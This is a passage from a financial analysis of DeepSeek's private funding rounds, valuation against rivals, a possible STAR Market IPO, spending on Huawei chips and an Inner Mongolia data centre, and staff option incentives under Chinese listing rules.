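| November | Same round, calculated from the register | About 500 | About 605 | Company register and reported amount raised |

In June, press estimates of the first round's post-money valuation ranged from just over 330 billion to 450 billion yuan. Three listed companies that had invested indirectly then published filings on the same evening, and their figures also appeared inconsistent. By-Health, a food supplement maker, paid 130 million yuan for 0.04%, which implies a valuation of 325 billion. Andon Health, a medical device maker, paid 750 million for 0.21%, which implies 357 billion. Anhui Korrun's filing, which gave its fund's stake as 0.8265%, implied 350.9 billion.

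Shanghai Securities News' *DeepSeek估值到底多少？三只A股公告数据“打架”* (2026) gives two experts' explanations for the differences. Tian Feng, who runs a research institute, thought investors might have paid different prices in different batches. Venture investor Feng Bo attributed the differences mainly to decimal places and the treatment of fund fees.

Rounding alone could explain the differences. A stake that rounds to 0.04% could be anything from 0.035% to 0.045%, so By-Health's payment implies a valuation between 289 billion and 371 billion yuan. Andon's implies one between 349 billion and 366 billion. Korrun's stake is given to four decimal places, and the valuation it implies falls inside both ranges, so all three could have paid the same price.

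The company register supports the Korrun figure too. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) reported that Korrun's fund owned 9.70% of Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round partnership, which owned 8.52% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two gives 0.826%.

This rules out the higher estimates, at least for these investors. Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication, gave a pre-money valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan, which implies roughly 418 billion post-money. At that price, the 2.9 billion yuan from Korrun's fund would have bought only 0.69%. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) gives a lower figure, "above CNY 330 billion", which is consistent with the filings because it is close to a conversion of "more than $50 billion".

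The pre-money valuation depends on whether Liang's 20 billion yuan is counted as new money. The outside investors received 8.8% of the company, which cost about 31 billion yuan at the Korrun price, so the company was worth 320 billion before their money arrived. Subtracting Liang's contribution as well gives 300 billion. The 320 billion figure fits the register better, because Liang's direct stake fell from 34% to 31.01%, in the same proportion as Ningbo Cheng'en's, so he apparently received no new shares alongside the outsiders.

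In mid-July, DeepSeek reportedly sought a valuation of 480 billion yuan for its second round, 37% more than the first round's post-money valuation. It halted the round and then resumed it in August at 500 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek's $74 Billion Mega-Raise Resumes Amid Price Hike Warning* (2026). In late September, the reported terms were still 50 billion yuan at that valuation. DeepSeek eventually accepted about twice as much money at roughly the same valuation.

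In November, Yicai Global put the final post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and the amount raised at 105.5 billion yuan. This implies a pre-money valuation of 510 billion yuan and means the new investors should own 17.1% of the company (105.5/615.5).

The second-round partnership alone owns 17.3%, and new shares total 17.4% including the small amount that probably went to the national AI fund. Dividing 105.5 billion yuan by 17.4% gives a post-money valuation of about 605 billion and a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion, which matches the price reported in the summer. The 615.5 billion figure is therefore probably about 10 billion too high, unless investors paid more than 105.5 billion, but an error of less than 2% makes little difference to what follows.

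Existing shares rose in value by about 42%, less than the headline figure of 75%. Investors who joined in June did so at a valuation of 351 billion yuan, and the next investors valued the company at 500 billion yuan before adding their own money.

### Comparison with rivals

Private valuations are easiest to judge against revenue, because none of these companies has steady profits. In September, Reuters gave values for five large model developers, not including MiniMax. The run rates below date from August and September. The table also shows annualised figures based on the most recent revenue that each company had reported or journalists had obtained.

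| Company | Value, September 2026 | Run rate | Value ÷ run rate | Earlier revenue, annualised | Value ÷ earlier revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $75 billion | $1 billion | 75 | $121 million (January–July) | 619 |
| Z.ai | $54 billion | $1.8 billion | 30 | $284 million (January–June) | 190 |
| MiniMax | – | $0.8 billion | – | $233 million (January–June) | – |
| Moonshot | $50 billion | – | – | – | – |
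| OpenAI | Up to $1 trillion | $40 billion | Up to 25 | $22.8 billion (January–March) | Up to 44 |
| Anthropic | Up to $2 trillion | Over $65 billion | Up to 31 | $46 billion (April–June) | Up to 43 |

DeepSeek had by far the highest ratio of valuation to annualized revenue in the table, even using its September run rate. Using Sacra's August run rate of $500 million, the ratio was higher still, at 150. The November valuation of $91.7 billion is 92 times the September run rate, although revenue may have grown since September.

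These values differ in kind. Z.ai's is a market price at which shareholders could sell. The American figures are the highest people were suggesting for planned IPOs, and DeepSeek's is a price it offered to selected private investors. Moonshot had no public accounts to use because it had filed confidentially for its Hong Kong IPO. If MiniMax traded at DeepSeek's multiple of 75, it would be worth $60 billion.

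Z.ai is the closest comparison because it also publishes its models and earns most of its money from an API. Its platform and cloud business brought in $122.8 million in the first half of 2026, or 86% of revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge*. Z.ai had nearly twice DeepSeek's revenue run rate in September but was worth about a quarter less.

Z.ai's share price also shows how quickly a market valuation can change. Its July share sale valued the company at about HK$739 billion, or $94 billion. By 9 September its market value was $54 billion. If both figures count the same shares, Z.ai lost more than 40% of its value in two months. DeepSeek's private price did not fall over that period, but it had little opportunity to, because nobody can trade at that price.

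### Whether the price is reasonable

Growth is the best financial argument for the price. By Sacra's estimates, DeepSeek's run rate rose more than eightyfold between the end of 2025 and September 2026. To justify $91.7 billion, DeepSeek would need a run rate of about $3.1 billion at Z.ai's multiple of 30, or $3.7 billion at OpenAI's multiple of 25. It has just reached $1 billion and could get there within a year or two. Its gross margin is also good, at 44.6%, compared with about 18% for MiniMax in the first half.

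Feng Bo put DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot in the top tier of Chinese model developers by value. He said DeepSeek's efficient use of model parameters and its work with Chinese hardware help support its valuation. Tian Feng judged that DeepSeek had the highest long-term strategic value of the three, while Moonshot had the most potential for growth and Z.ai offered the most certainty. Some investors consider current cash flow a poor guide and are pricing DeepSeek on its future models and its chance of achieving artificial general intelligence, according to a Caijing report relayed by 凤凰网.

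Scarcity and state backing add to demand for DeepSeek's shares and can keep the price high for a long time, though neither creates revenue. Investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek would sell, and a mainland listing would give ordinary Chinese investors a rare chance to own part of a leading model developer. Because the national AI fund and other state investors hold stakes, the government is more likely to support DeepSeek if it runs into trouble.

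The first argument against the valuation is that DeepSeek's revenue is small. For a second-round investor to earn 15% a year for five years, DeepSeek would have to be worth about 1.24 trillion yuan at the end, even if it issued no more shares. At 25 times annual profit, that would require a profit of nearly 50 billion yuan a year. DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was less than 1% of that profit.

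Getting there would require much more usage, because DeepSeek cannot keep multiplying its prices while others can sell the same models. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot among Z.ai's competitors, and they also compete with DeepSeek. Alibaba and ByteDance can subsidize cheap models with profits from other businesses. DeepSeek uses less than 30% of its computing to serve customers. More usage would also require more chips, and US export controls make it difficult to add them quickly.

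The private rounds are also a weak test of the price, because DeepSeek chose who could take part and investors who thought the company too expensive had no way to bet against it. Enough investors were willing to buy in at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, but the average investor might not be.

On the available numbers, the price makes sense only if DeepSeek's business becomes several times larger than it is now. That is possible for a company growing this fast. But DeepSeek's multiple leaves much less room for disappointing results than Z.ai's, and Z.ai's still fell sharply.

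### How much an IPO could raise

DeepSeek has not decided how much to raise, so any figure is an illustration. If *P* is the pre-money valuation and *s* is the new shares' portion of the enlarged company, the amount raised is:

*P* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

DeepSeek's last reported post-money valuation was 615.5 billion yuan. If the share price stayed the same, issuing new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company would raise about 68 billion yuan ($10 billion) and bring the valuation to about 684 billion yuan. The amount raised is 615.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, with the division by 0.9 needed because the 10% is a share of the company after the new shares are added.

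| Pre-money valuation (billion yuan) | Raised by selling 10% | Raised by selling 12% | Raised by selling 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 | 27 | 35 |
| 400 | 44 | 55 | 71 |
| 500 | 56 | 68 | 88 |
| 615.5 | 68 | 84 | 109 |
| 800 | 89 | 109 | 141 |

The 200 billion row shows roughly what DeepSeek would be worth at Z.ai's September multiple and a $1 billion run rate. The table starts at 10% because Shanghai's rules normally require a company with share capital above 400 million yuan to offer at least 10% of its shares to the public. Smaller companies must offer 25%. DeepSeek has enough assets to exceed 400 million yuan of share capital when it converts into a joint-stock company.

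At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, DeepSeek would raise more than CXMT's 57.9 billion even if it sold only the minimum 10%. Its prospectus would have to explain why it needed the money so soon after raising 156.5 billion privately. It could raise less only by accepting a lower price, unless regulators let it sell a smaller stake.

Investors who joined in June would break even at a pre-money IPO valuation of about 425 billion yuan, after accounting for shares issued since then. Second-round investors would need about 605 billion yuan. An IPO at 500 billion yuan would therefore give the first group a paper profit of nearly 18% and the second a loss of about 17%. The second group includes CITIC Securities, which would help set the IPO price.

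### How the STAR Market sets a price

The STAR Market has no fixed ceiling on the offer price. After institutions bid, the sponsor removes the highest bids, normally about 3% of the total, so that a few extreme offers cannot push up the price. It then calculates the median and the weighted average of the remaining bids, both for all institutions and for long-term investors such as mutual funds, pension funds and insurers. If the company sets a price above the lowest of these four numbers, it must publish a special risk warning.

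Bidders cannot value a loss-making company by the usual ratio of price to profit. They would probably look at revenue multiples for Z.ai and MiniMax, at mainland chip companies and at the price of DeepSeek's second round. That price is likely to become an informal floor in the negotiations, because a lower offer would embarrass both DeepSeek and its investors, though bidders are free to go below it.

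The share price can move without limit for the first five days of trading, and by up to 20% a day after that. A large rise on the first day would benefit the people who received shares in the offering, not DeepSeek. If DeepSeek raised 68 billion yuan and the price then doubled, it would have received 68 billion yuan for shares that investors valued at 137 billion. A low offer price therefore costs the company money, though it makes the sale more likely to succeed.

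### What audited accounts would settle

Audited accounts for 2026 would replace the run rates with actual revenue. Quarterly figures, if DeepSeek included them, would show how much sales rose after the August price increase. Combined with the usage data that applicants under the fifth standard must provide, they would also show whether the rise came from heavier use of the models or only from higher prices.

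The accounts would show API revenue separately from other income and list the largest customers. If a few shareholders, such as Tencent or Meituan, bought a large part of the service, bidders would have reason to treat that revenue as less secure. Bidders could also use the accounts to check the 82.9% API margin, which depends on how DeepSeek divides the cost of its computers between serving customers and training models. Moving costs from one to the other can change the margin without changing the overall loss.

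DeepSeek's new cash will earn interest. At 1.5%, 100 billion yuan on deposit would bring in 1.5 billion yuan a year, more than the reported loss for all of 2025. DeepSeek could therefore report a smaller loss, or even a profit, without its models earning any more. Operating profit before interest and investment gains would be a better guide to the business.

The prospectus has to set out the recent changes in DeepSeek's share capital and the price new shareholders paid. It should therefore also show whether the second round valued the company at 605 billion or 615.5 billion yuan, and what Liang received for his 20 billion.

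## Paying for computing and new models

Computing is DeepSeek's largest cost, and reports of its spending plans come mainly from anonymous sources. DeepSeek has confirmed, through announcements and job adverts, that it serves users with Huawei chips and has recruited people to run a data centre in Inner Mongolia. It has not confirmed the size of that data centre, the number of chips it wants or its reported work on its own chip.

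### The data centre in Inner Mongolia

In late July 2026, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek planned to add about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity at Ulanqab. The city is about 320 km from Beijing and has a cool climate and cheap wind and solar power. DeepSeek would build some of the capacity and lease the rest, and the first of it would open between the end of 2027 and early 2028. DeepSeek did not comment, according to Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), but its job adverts in April had already named Ulanqab as a workplace for data-centre managers and engineers.

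In September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for the site. Huxiu's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026) gave a quoted price of more than 250,000 yuan per chip. At that price, the chips alone would cost more than 40 billion yuan. The price DeepSeek would pay is not public.

Buildings, cooling and networks add to that. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the research group Epoch AI projects that a building due in 2028 will add $5.1 billion to the full cost of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. The building would hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which works out to $67,000 per chip. At that rate, 160,000 chips would cost $10.7 billion, or 72 billion yuan.

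Those chips would use less than a third of a gigawatt. Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion so far for 170 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt would cost roughly $38 billion, or 250 billion yuan. DeepSeek would pay less up front if it leased part of the site. The cost would also be lower if the reported gigawatt includes power for cooling, because Epoch AI counts only the computers' power.

Electricity is cheap by comparison. A gigawatt of capacity running all year uses about 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost 3.1 billion yuan at the 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour that some Ulanqab data centres reportedly pay.

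### Serving users on Huawei chips

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The company said the system already handled substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The system had already processed and stored most of the input text, which makes requests faster and cheaper to handle.

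Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reported DeepSeek's calculation that each chip earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip bought for 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about three months if it ran around the clock, or in nearly ten months at 30% utilisation. A Tencent Cloud manager quoted by Huxiu put average utilisation in Chinese AI data centres below 30%.

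Liang told investors in May that the payback period was also ten months, according to a leaked transcript. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that one of the company's institutional investors vouched for it.

DeepSeek may find it harder to attract enough customers than to serve them. If each chip earned 118 yuan an hour, about 6,500 fully used chips would bring in $1 billion a year, which was DeepSeek's entire reported revenue run rate in September. Fully using 160,000 chips would take about 25 times as much paid use, although the free chatbot and research would occupy some of them. DeepSeek's reported revenue and gross margin imply that serving customers cost only about 260 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

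### Training new models

The $5.576 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of research. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing in a whole development programme. The rest goes on experiments, smaller trial models and further training after the main run (post-training).

Cunningham took Moonshot's K3 as an example and estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could complete its main training run in about 49 days, or up to 146 if the chips ran inefficiently or often failed. A whole programme of that size would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. At 250,000 yuan each, they would cost 12.5 billion to 25 billion yuan, though DeepSeek could reuse them for later models.

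DeepSeek has no current plans to train on the 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode (2026). Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs. He estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip matches about three Ascend 950DTs when serving users and eight to ten when training.

The Huawei chips could still help develop new models. Much of post-training consists of generating many answers with a model and scoring them, which uses hardware in a similar way to serving users.

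### DeepSeek's own chip

In July 2026, Reuters cited three people who said DeepSeek had been working on its own chip for about a year. The chip would run models rather than train them. DeepSeek had been hiring engineers and meeting possible partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facing US export controls, China's DeepSeek plans to make its own chips* (2026).

字母榜 put the one-off cost of designing such a chip at about 3 billion yuan with China's 7-nanometre manufacturing process, or 3.5 billion to 7 billion with a more advanced 3-nanometre process. Including mass production and related data-centre work, the total could exceed 10 billion yuan. Design usually takes 18 to 24 months, so the chip is unlikely to reduce DeepSeek's purchases from Huawei much before 2028.

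| Plan | Estimated cost (billion yuan) | Source and date of estimate | Confirmed by DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 Huawei chips | 40 for chips alone; 72 installed | Huxiu, September 2026; Epoch AI, November 2026 | No |
| One gigawatt of data centres | Up to 250 | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Only that it recruited for Ulanqab |
| Serving users | 0.26 for January–July 2026; 3.1 a year for electricity at one gigawatt | Reported revenue and margin, August 2026; Huxiu, September 2026 | Use of Huawei chips, but not the costs |
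| A large training programme | 12.5–25 for chips | Cunningham, August 2026, at the price in Huxiu | No |
| Its own chip | 3–7 for design; over 10 in total | 字母榜, July 2026 | No |

### Chip supply limits what DeepSeek can spend

DeepSeek may have trouble spending its money quickly. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei may be able to make only a few hundred thousand 950DT chips in 2026 because advanced memory and other parts are scarce, and that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to deliver. Demand within China was so strong that Huawei shelved its overseas chip sales (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

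US export controls prevent Nvidia from freely selling its most powerful chips to China. In November Caixin reported that new US limits on exports to South-East Asia and Brazil had blocked one way Chinese companies rented computing abroad. DeepSeek could avoid depending on Huawei's designs by developing its own chip, but that chip would probably compete for the same scarce memory and factory capacity.

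Epoch AI's comparison of data centres in November shows how far behind this leaves Chinese developers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the Horinger site could use, and records of Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

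At the performance Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would be equivalent to about 78,000 H100s, making its new cluster roughly as powerful as Horinger is today. This would still be a big increase for DeepSeek. In May, Liang reportedly put its total at about 20,000 chips of that class and said it was working with a twentieth of American computing resources. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) also reports that he described production capacity, not software, as the bottleneck for Chinese chips.

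The shortage should ease slowly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows.

### How long the private money would last

The budget below assumes that DeepSeek has spent none of the reported 156.5 billion yuan from its two private funding rounds, and it excludes interest and loans. The figures in both columns are assumptions, not DeepSeek's forecasts.

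| Billion yuan a year | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips for serving users | 19 | 84 |
| Chips for training | Included above | 8 |
| Designing and producing its own chip | 1.5 | 5 |
| Electricity, wages and other costs | 2.5 | 6 |
| Less revenue from customers | −3 | −3 |
| **Net spending** | **20** | **100** |
| **Years until 156.5 billion runs out** | **7.8** | **1.6** |

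The low column assumes DeepSeek keeps spending at the pace of January to July 2026, when it reportedly spent 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure. The high column assumes it buys a gigawatt of computing capacity outright over three years, along with 100,000 training chips.

The high assumption is probably unrealistic for now. A gigawatt would power more than 550,000 Ascend 950DTs at the power use Epoch AI assumes, and Huawei has many other customers. In a more likely case, DeepSeek buys the 160,000 chips and their data centre over two years for 72 billion yuan, and its other costs and revenue match the low column. It would then have more than 80 billion yuan left after the two years.

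### Whether DeepSeek needs an IPO

These figures support part of Gordon's argument, made in Fortune in July, that DeepSeek "doesn't really need external funds" because High-Flyer could pay for years of AI research. Liang seems to have thought the business could soon support itself. In the leaked transcript, published as Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), he said annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all costs, including research. DeepSeek's run rate reportedly reached that level four months later.

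But $1 billion is about 6.7 billion yuan, and DeepSeek had spent more than that on computing infrastructure alone by the end of July, so Liang's estimate must have left out much of the expansion. 字母榜 cited a Bloomberg estimate of $36 billion for his personal wealth in July, but most of that was presumably his DeepSeek stake, which he could turn into cash only by selling shares or borrowing against them.

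Rivals' budgets are a better reason for DeepSeek to raise more. ByteDance increased its planned capital spending for 2026 from 160 billion to 200 billion yuan, according to 字母榜, so it could spend more in one year than DeepSeek has raised in total. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were projected to spend a combined $674 billion in 2026, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* At that rate, they would spend as much as DeepSeek raised in both rounds in less than two weeks. These companies also have other businesses, and DeepSeek has competed with far fewer chips. Even so, The Information reported in June that Anthropic's Mythos model had first prompted DeepSeek to raise money.

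An IPO would not close that gap. Selling 10% of DeepSeek at its last private price might raise 68 billion yuan, which would pay for about eight months of spending under the high assumption.

In the longer term, a listing would let DeepSeek sell shares again. Under CSRC guidance from 2023, a listed company must normally wait 18 months after one share sale before its board approves another. The wait falls to six months if the company has spent most of the money from the earlier sale or is spending it as planned. Each sale can increase the number of shares by up to 30%. For a company worth 684 billion yuan, that is as much as 205 billion yuan, three times the illustrative IPO. Lenders also tend to be more comfortable with a company that publishes audited accounts.

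DeepSeek therefore does not need an IPO to pay for the chips it reportedly wants. Its private money would last well beyond a listing in late 2027 under the low assumption, and until about mid-2028 even under the high one. An IPO makes more sense as preparation for the years after that, when chips may be easier to buy and each new model may cost more.

### Rules on spending the proceeds

A Chinese company's IPO prospectus must name the projects the proceeds will pay for, give a budget and timetable for each, and explain why they are feasible. On the STAR Market, the projects must involve technological innovation and relate to the company's main business. The company may not use the proceeds for financial investments, so DeepSeek could not put them in High-Flyer's trading funds. It may keep money it does not yet need in safe, short-term products.

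The money goes into a dedicated bank account. Within a month of receiving it, the company signs an agreement that lets the sponsor and the bank monitor withdrawals. The sponsor inspects the spending at least every six months, the board publishes a progress report twice a year, and an auditor checks the company's statement of how it spent the money once a year.

To cancel a project or move its money elsewhere, the company needs a board decision, an opinion from the sponsor and a shareholder vote. Liang could easily win that vote, but he would have to make the change public. The Securities Law bars a company from publicly selling new shares if it has changed the use of proceeds without approval and has not corrected the change. That ban would matter to DeepSeek if it planned to raise money repeatedly.

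Slow chip deliveries could force DeepSeek to reassess its projects. If a project stalls for more than a year, or passes its deadline with less than half its budget spent, the company must reassess whether the project is still worthwhile and disclose the result. DeepSeek would be wise to set a cautious timetable for any project that depends on Huawei.

### Telling research from other spending

The table of projects in DeepSeek's prospectus may not show clearly how much the company would spend on research, because project names can be vague. For example, according to 字母榜, Z.ai assigned 55% of the money from its July share sale to core research, 15% to commercial expansion, and 30% to working capital and short-term debts from earlier purchases of computing. The 30% could include computers used for research, while servers bought with the 55% could later serve customers.

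The detailed budgets are more informative. Spending on researchers' pay, training data and chips reserved for training would suggest the money is for new models. A large purchase of Ascend 950DTs for Ulanqab would mostly add capacity for users, unless DeepSeek also set aside time on them for post-training.

Even a detailed budget covers only the IPO money. DeepSeek could spend all of it on data centres and use its private funds for research, or do the reverse. Readers would need to compare the project table with total research spending in the accounts and with the share of computing that goes to customers, reportedly less than 30% in 2026. Regardless of how the projects were labelled, if that share rose sharply while research spending stayed flat, DeepSeek would be moving towards products.

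## Keeping researchers with shares and options

DeepSeek's other reported reason for an IPO is to keep its staff after losing some to rivals. But the departures identified in the press happened between late 2025 and April 2026, before DeepSeek had any outside investors. In November, 投资界 reported that news of departures had been rare since the first funding round.

### Who left, and on what terms

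| Researcher | Known for | New employer | Date of move | Reported pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | V2 and V3 | Xiaomi, as head of its MiMo model team | Announced 12 November 2025 | About 10 million yuan a year, unconfirmed |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek's first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan model team | Late 2025 | None |
| Ruan Chong | Core researcher | The self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, as chief scientist | January 2026 | None |
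| Guo Daya | R1 | ByteDance's Seed laboratory | April 2026 | Average of up to 100 million yuan a year, denied |

Luo's move is the best documented, because she announced it herself on X, according to Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025). Her pay is less certain. The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomi's large model team* reported rumours of 10 million yuan a year, while VnExpress' *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* put the offer in the "tens of millions" and said neither she nor Xiaomi had confirmed it. The usual Chinese phrase for her pay, 千万年薪, means ten million yuan a year, so the higher figure may be a translation error.

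The figure for Guo came from unnamed sources who spoke to the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, repeated it, adding that the total depended on the value of stock options. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied it the same day. He said everyone who joined Seed received cash plus ByteDance and Doubao options, which staff earn gradually over four years by staying, according to Yicai Global (2026). A standard pay structure could still produce a very large total if the options were valued generously. Later articles gave Guo a "total package" of nearly 100 million yuan, or about 25 million a year if it covered the four years.

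The moves of Wang Bingxuan and Ruan rest on Chinese press reports, which name their employers but not their pay.

Those who left are a small fraction of DeepSeek's researchers. In *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, 万 (2026) counted ten people marked as departed among the V4 technical report's nearly 300 authors, or about 3%. But they included important people, and 万 noted that rivals had hired people who worked on base models, reasoning, multimodal models and text recognition at DeepSeek. ByteDance has also lost staff. Nearly 70 specialists left its Seed team in a year, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The article does not give the Seed team's size, so its figures don't show which company loses staff faster.

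### Headcount and hiring

DeepSeek had about 300 employees when it advertised 150 more jobs in September, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026), so filling them all would increase the workforce by half. The June plan to double every department implies a total of 600 or more. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) lists 33 positions in the June drive, which did include research.

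DeepSeek can attract experienced people too. In May it hired an engineer from the trading firm Jane Street for its harness team, which builds the software that turns a model into an agent (Chow, 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*). In October it merged that team with its web, app and platform teams into a product department and began looking for product managers, according to 投资界. A listing would therefore have to give incentives to a larger and more varied workforce than the one that built V3 and R1.

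### Why DeepSeek's options were hard to value

An employee option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. It pays off only if the shares become worth more than that price and the employee can eventually sell them. Before June 2026, DeepSeek's staff had little basis for judging whether either would happen, because no outside investor had paid for shares and Liang was in no hurry to list. 金融界 wrote that the options had no outside valuation and had come to look like blank paper. Meanwhile, Z.ai's shares rose from HK$116.20 in its January IPO to as high as HK$2,980.

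Accounts differ on how many options DeepSeek had granted by then. Huxiu's *500亿，梁文锋"不学"任正非了* (2026) described DeepSeek as lacking a mature option scheme and able to create one only by raising outside funding. According to *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026), Liang said in the leaked transcript that staff had received options with the financing and that this had largely removed the risk of their leaving. The accounts are compatible if the earlier grants were small or informal.

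投资界 reports that important and long-serving staff now have sizeable option grants. Public ownership records show no separate staff shareholding vehicle, though options do not appear in those records until someone exercises them. Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership Liang controls, could also be holding shares for staff, but nobody has reported that it is.

The two funding rounds put a price on DeepSeek's shares, so staff could estimate what their options might be worth, but they still had nowhere to sell the shares. A listing would give the shares a market price every trading day and, after any lock-up, let staff sell them to buyers who do not need DeepSeek's permission.

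DeepSeek could let staff sell some of their shares without listing. ByteDance, which is also unlisted, regularly buys shares back from employees, and DeepSeek has enough money to do the same.

### Cash pay and equity

DeepSeek can use IPO proceeds to pay researchers' salaries if the prospectus includes them in the budget of a research project. But it has already raised 156.5 billion yuan privately, so it could afford very high pay without listing. Giving all 300 employees 10 million yuan a year, the amount rumoured for Luo, would cost 3 billion yuan a year. ChinaTechNews put the top packages in the Chinese market at 20 million yuan a year.

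Shares and options let DeepSeek reward researchers without spending the proceeds of the listing. When staff exercise options, the company issues new shares, which dilutes existing shareholders. At the last reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, 1% of DeepSeek is worth about 6.2 billion yuan, or roughly 20 million yuan for each of 300 employees. Liang could avoid diluting the other investors by giving staff some of his own shares.

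A source told Reuters that DeepSeek plans to use IPO proceeds for staff incentives. Taken literally, that means cash, which DeepSeek does not lack. The source may have meant that a listing would make DeepSeek's shares and options more attractive, which is a better reason for an IPO.

Options also count as an expense in DeepSeek's accounts. The company estimates their value when it grants them and spreads the expense over the years in which staff earn them. A large plan would therefore increase DeepSeek's reported losses without reducing its cash.

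### An invented option grant

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares and is worth 350 billion yuan, or 350 yuan a share. It gives a researcher options on 20,000 shares. Later fundraising and an IPO add 250 million shares, so her options cover 0.0016% of the company instead of 0.0020%. The table shows her gain before tax at two possible exercise prices.

| Company value when she exercises | Value per share | Gain if the exercise price is 350 yuan | Gain if the exercise price is 150 yuan |
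|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion yuan | 200 yuan | None | 1 million yuan |
| 500 billion yuan | 400 yuan | 1 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| 1,000 billion yuan | 800 yuan | 9 million yuan | 13 million yuan |

At 500 billion yuan, the company's value has risen by 43% but its share price by only 14%, because part of the increase is new investors' money. With an exercise price of 350 yuan and a share price of 800, the researcher pays 7 million yuan for shares worth 16 million. Her gain of 9 million yuan comes at the other shareholders' expense. If 300 employees had the same grant, they would own about 0.5% of the company and gain 2.7 billion yuan in total.

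A lock-up adds risk because she has to pay the 7 million yuan before she can sell any shares. If the price falls from 800 yuan to 400 during the lock-up, her gain shrinks from 9 million yuan to 1 million. Chinese income tax normally applies to the gain on the day of exercise, at rates of up to 45%, so she could still owe nearly 4 million yuan in tax.

### Option rules for a STAR Market listing

CSRC guidance from 2023 allows a company to adopt an option plan before it applies and let staff exercise the options after it lists. It sets several conditions:

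- The options may in principle cover no more than 15% of the shares that exist before the listing, and the company may not hold any in reserve for future recipients.
- The exercise price should in principle be no lower than the latest audited net assets per share, or an appraised value.
- During the review, the company may not adopt a new plan and staff may not exercise options.
- Staff who exercise after the listing must promise not to sell those shares for 36 months.

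The 15% size cap should not constrain DeepSeek. At the company's last reported valuation, a 15% stake is worth about 92 billion yuan, or more than 300 million yuan per employee. The exercise price could also be fairly low, since the 156.5 billion yuan DeepSeek has raised is about a quarter of the company's valuation.

The ban on a reserve is more awkward for DeepSeek because it plans to double in size. Moore Threads and CXMT took five to seven months from the acceptance of their applications to their first day of trading. Anyone DeepSeek hired during such a period would have to wait until after the listing for options. DeepSeek has not yet applied, so it can still adopt or enlarge a plan, but it would need to decide who gets what before filing.

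When staff can sell their shares depends on how and when they get them. The dates below assume that DeepSeek lists in September 2027 while still making losses.

| How staff get shares | Earliest sale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary staff exercise before the application | September 2028, or 36 months after getting the shares if they did so in the year before the application |
| Core technical staff exercise before the application | Start of 2031, or earlier if DeepSeek becomes profitable, subject to the limits above |
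| Staff exercise pre-listing options after the listing | September 2030 |
| DeepSeek grants new options after the listing | About 12 months after the grant |

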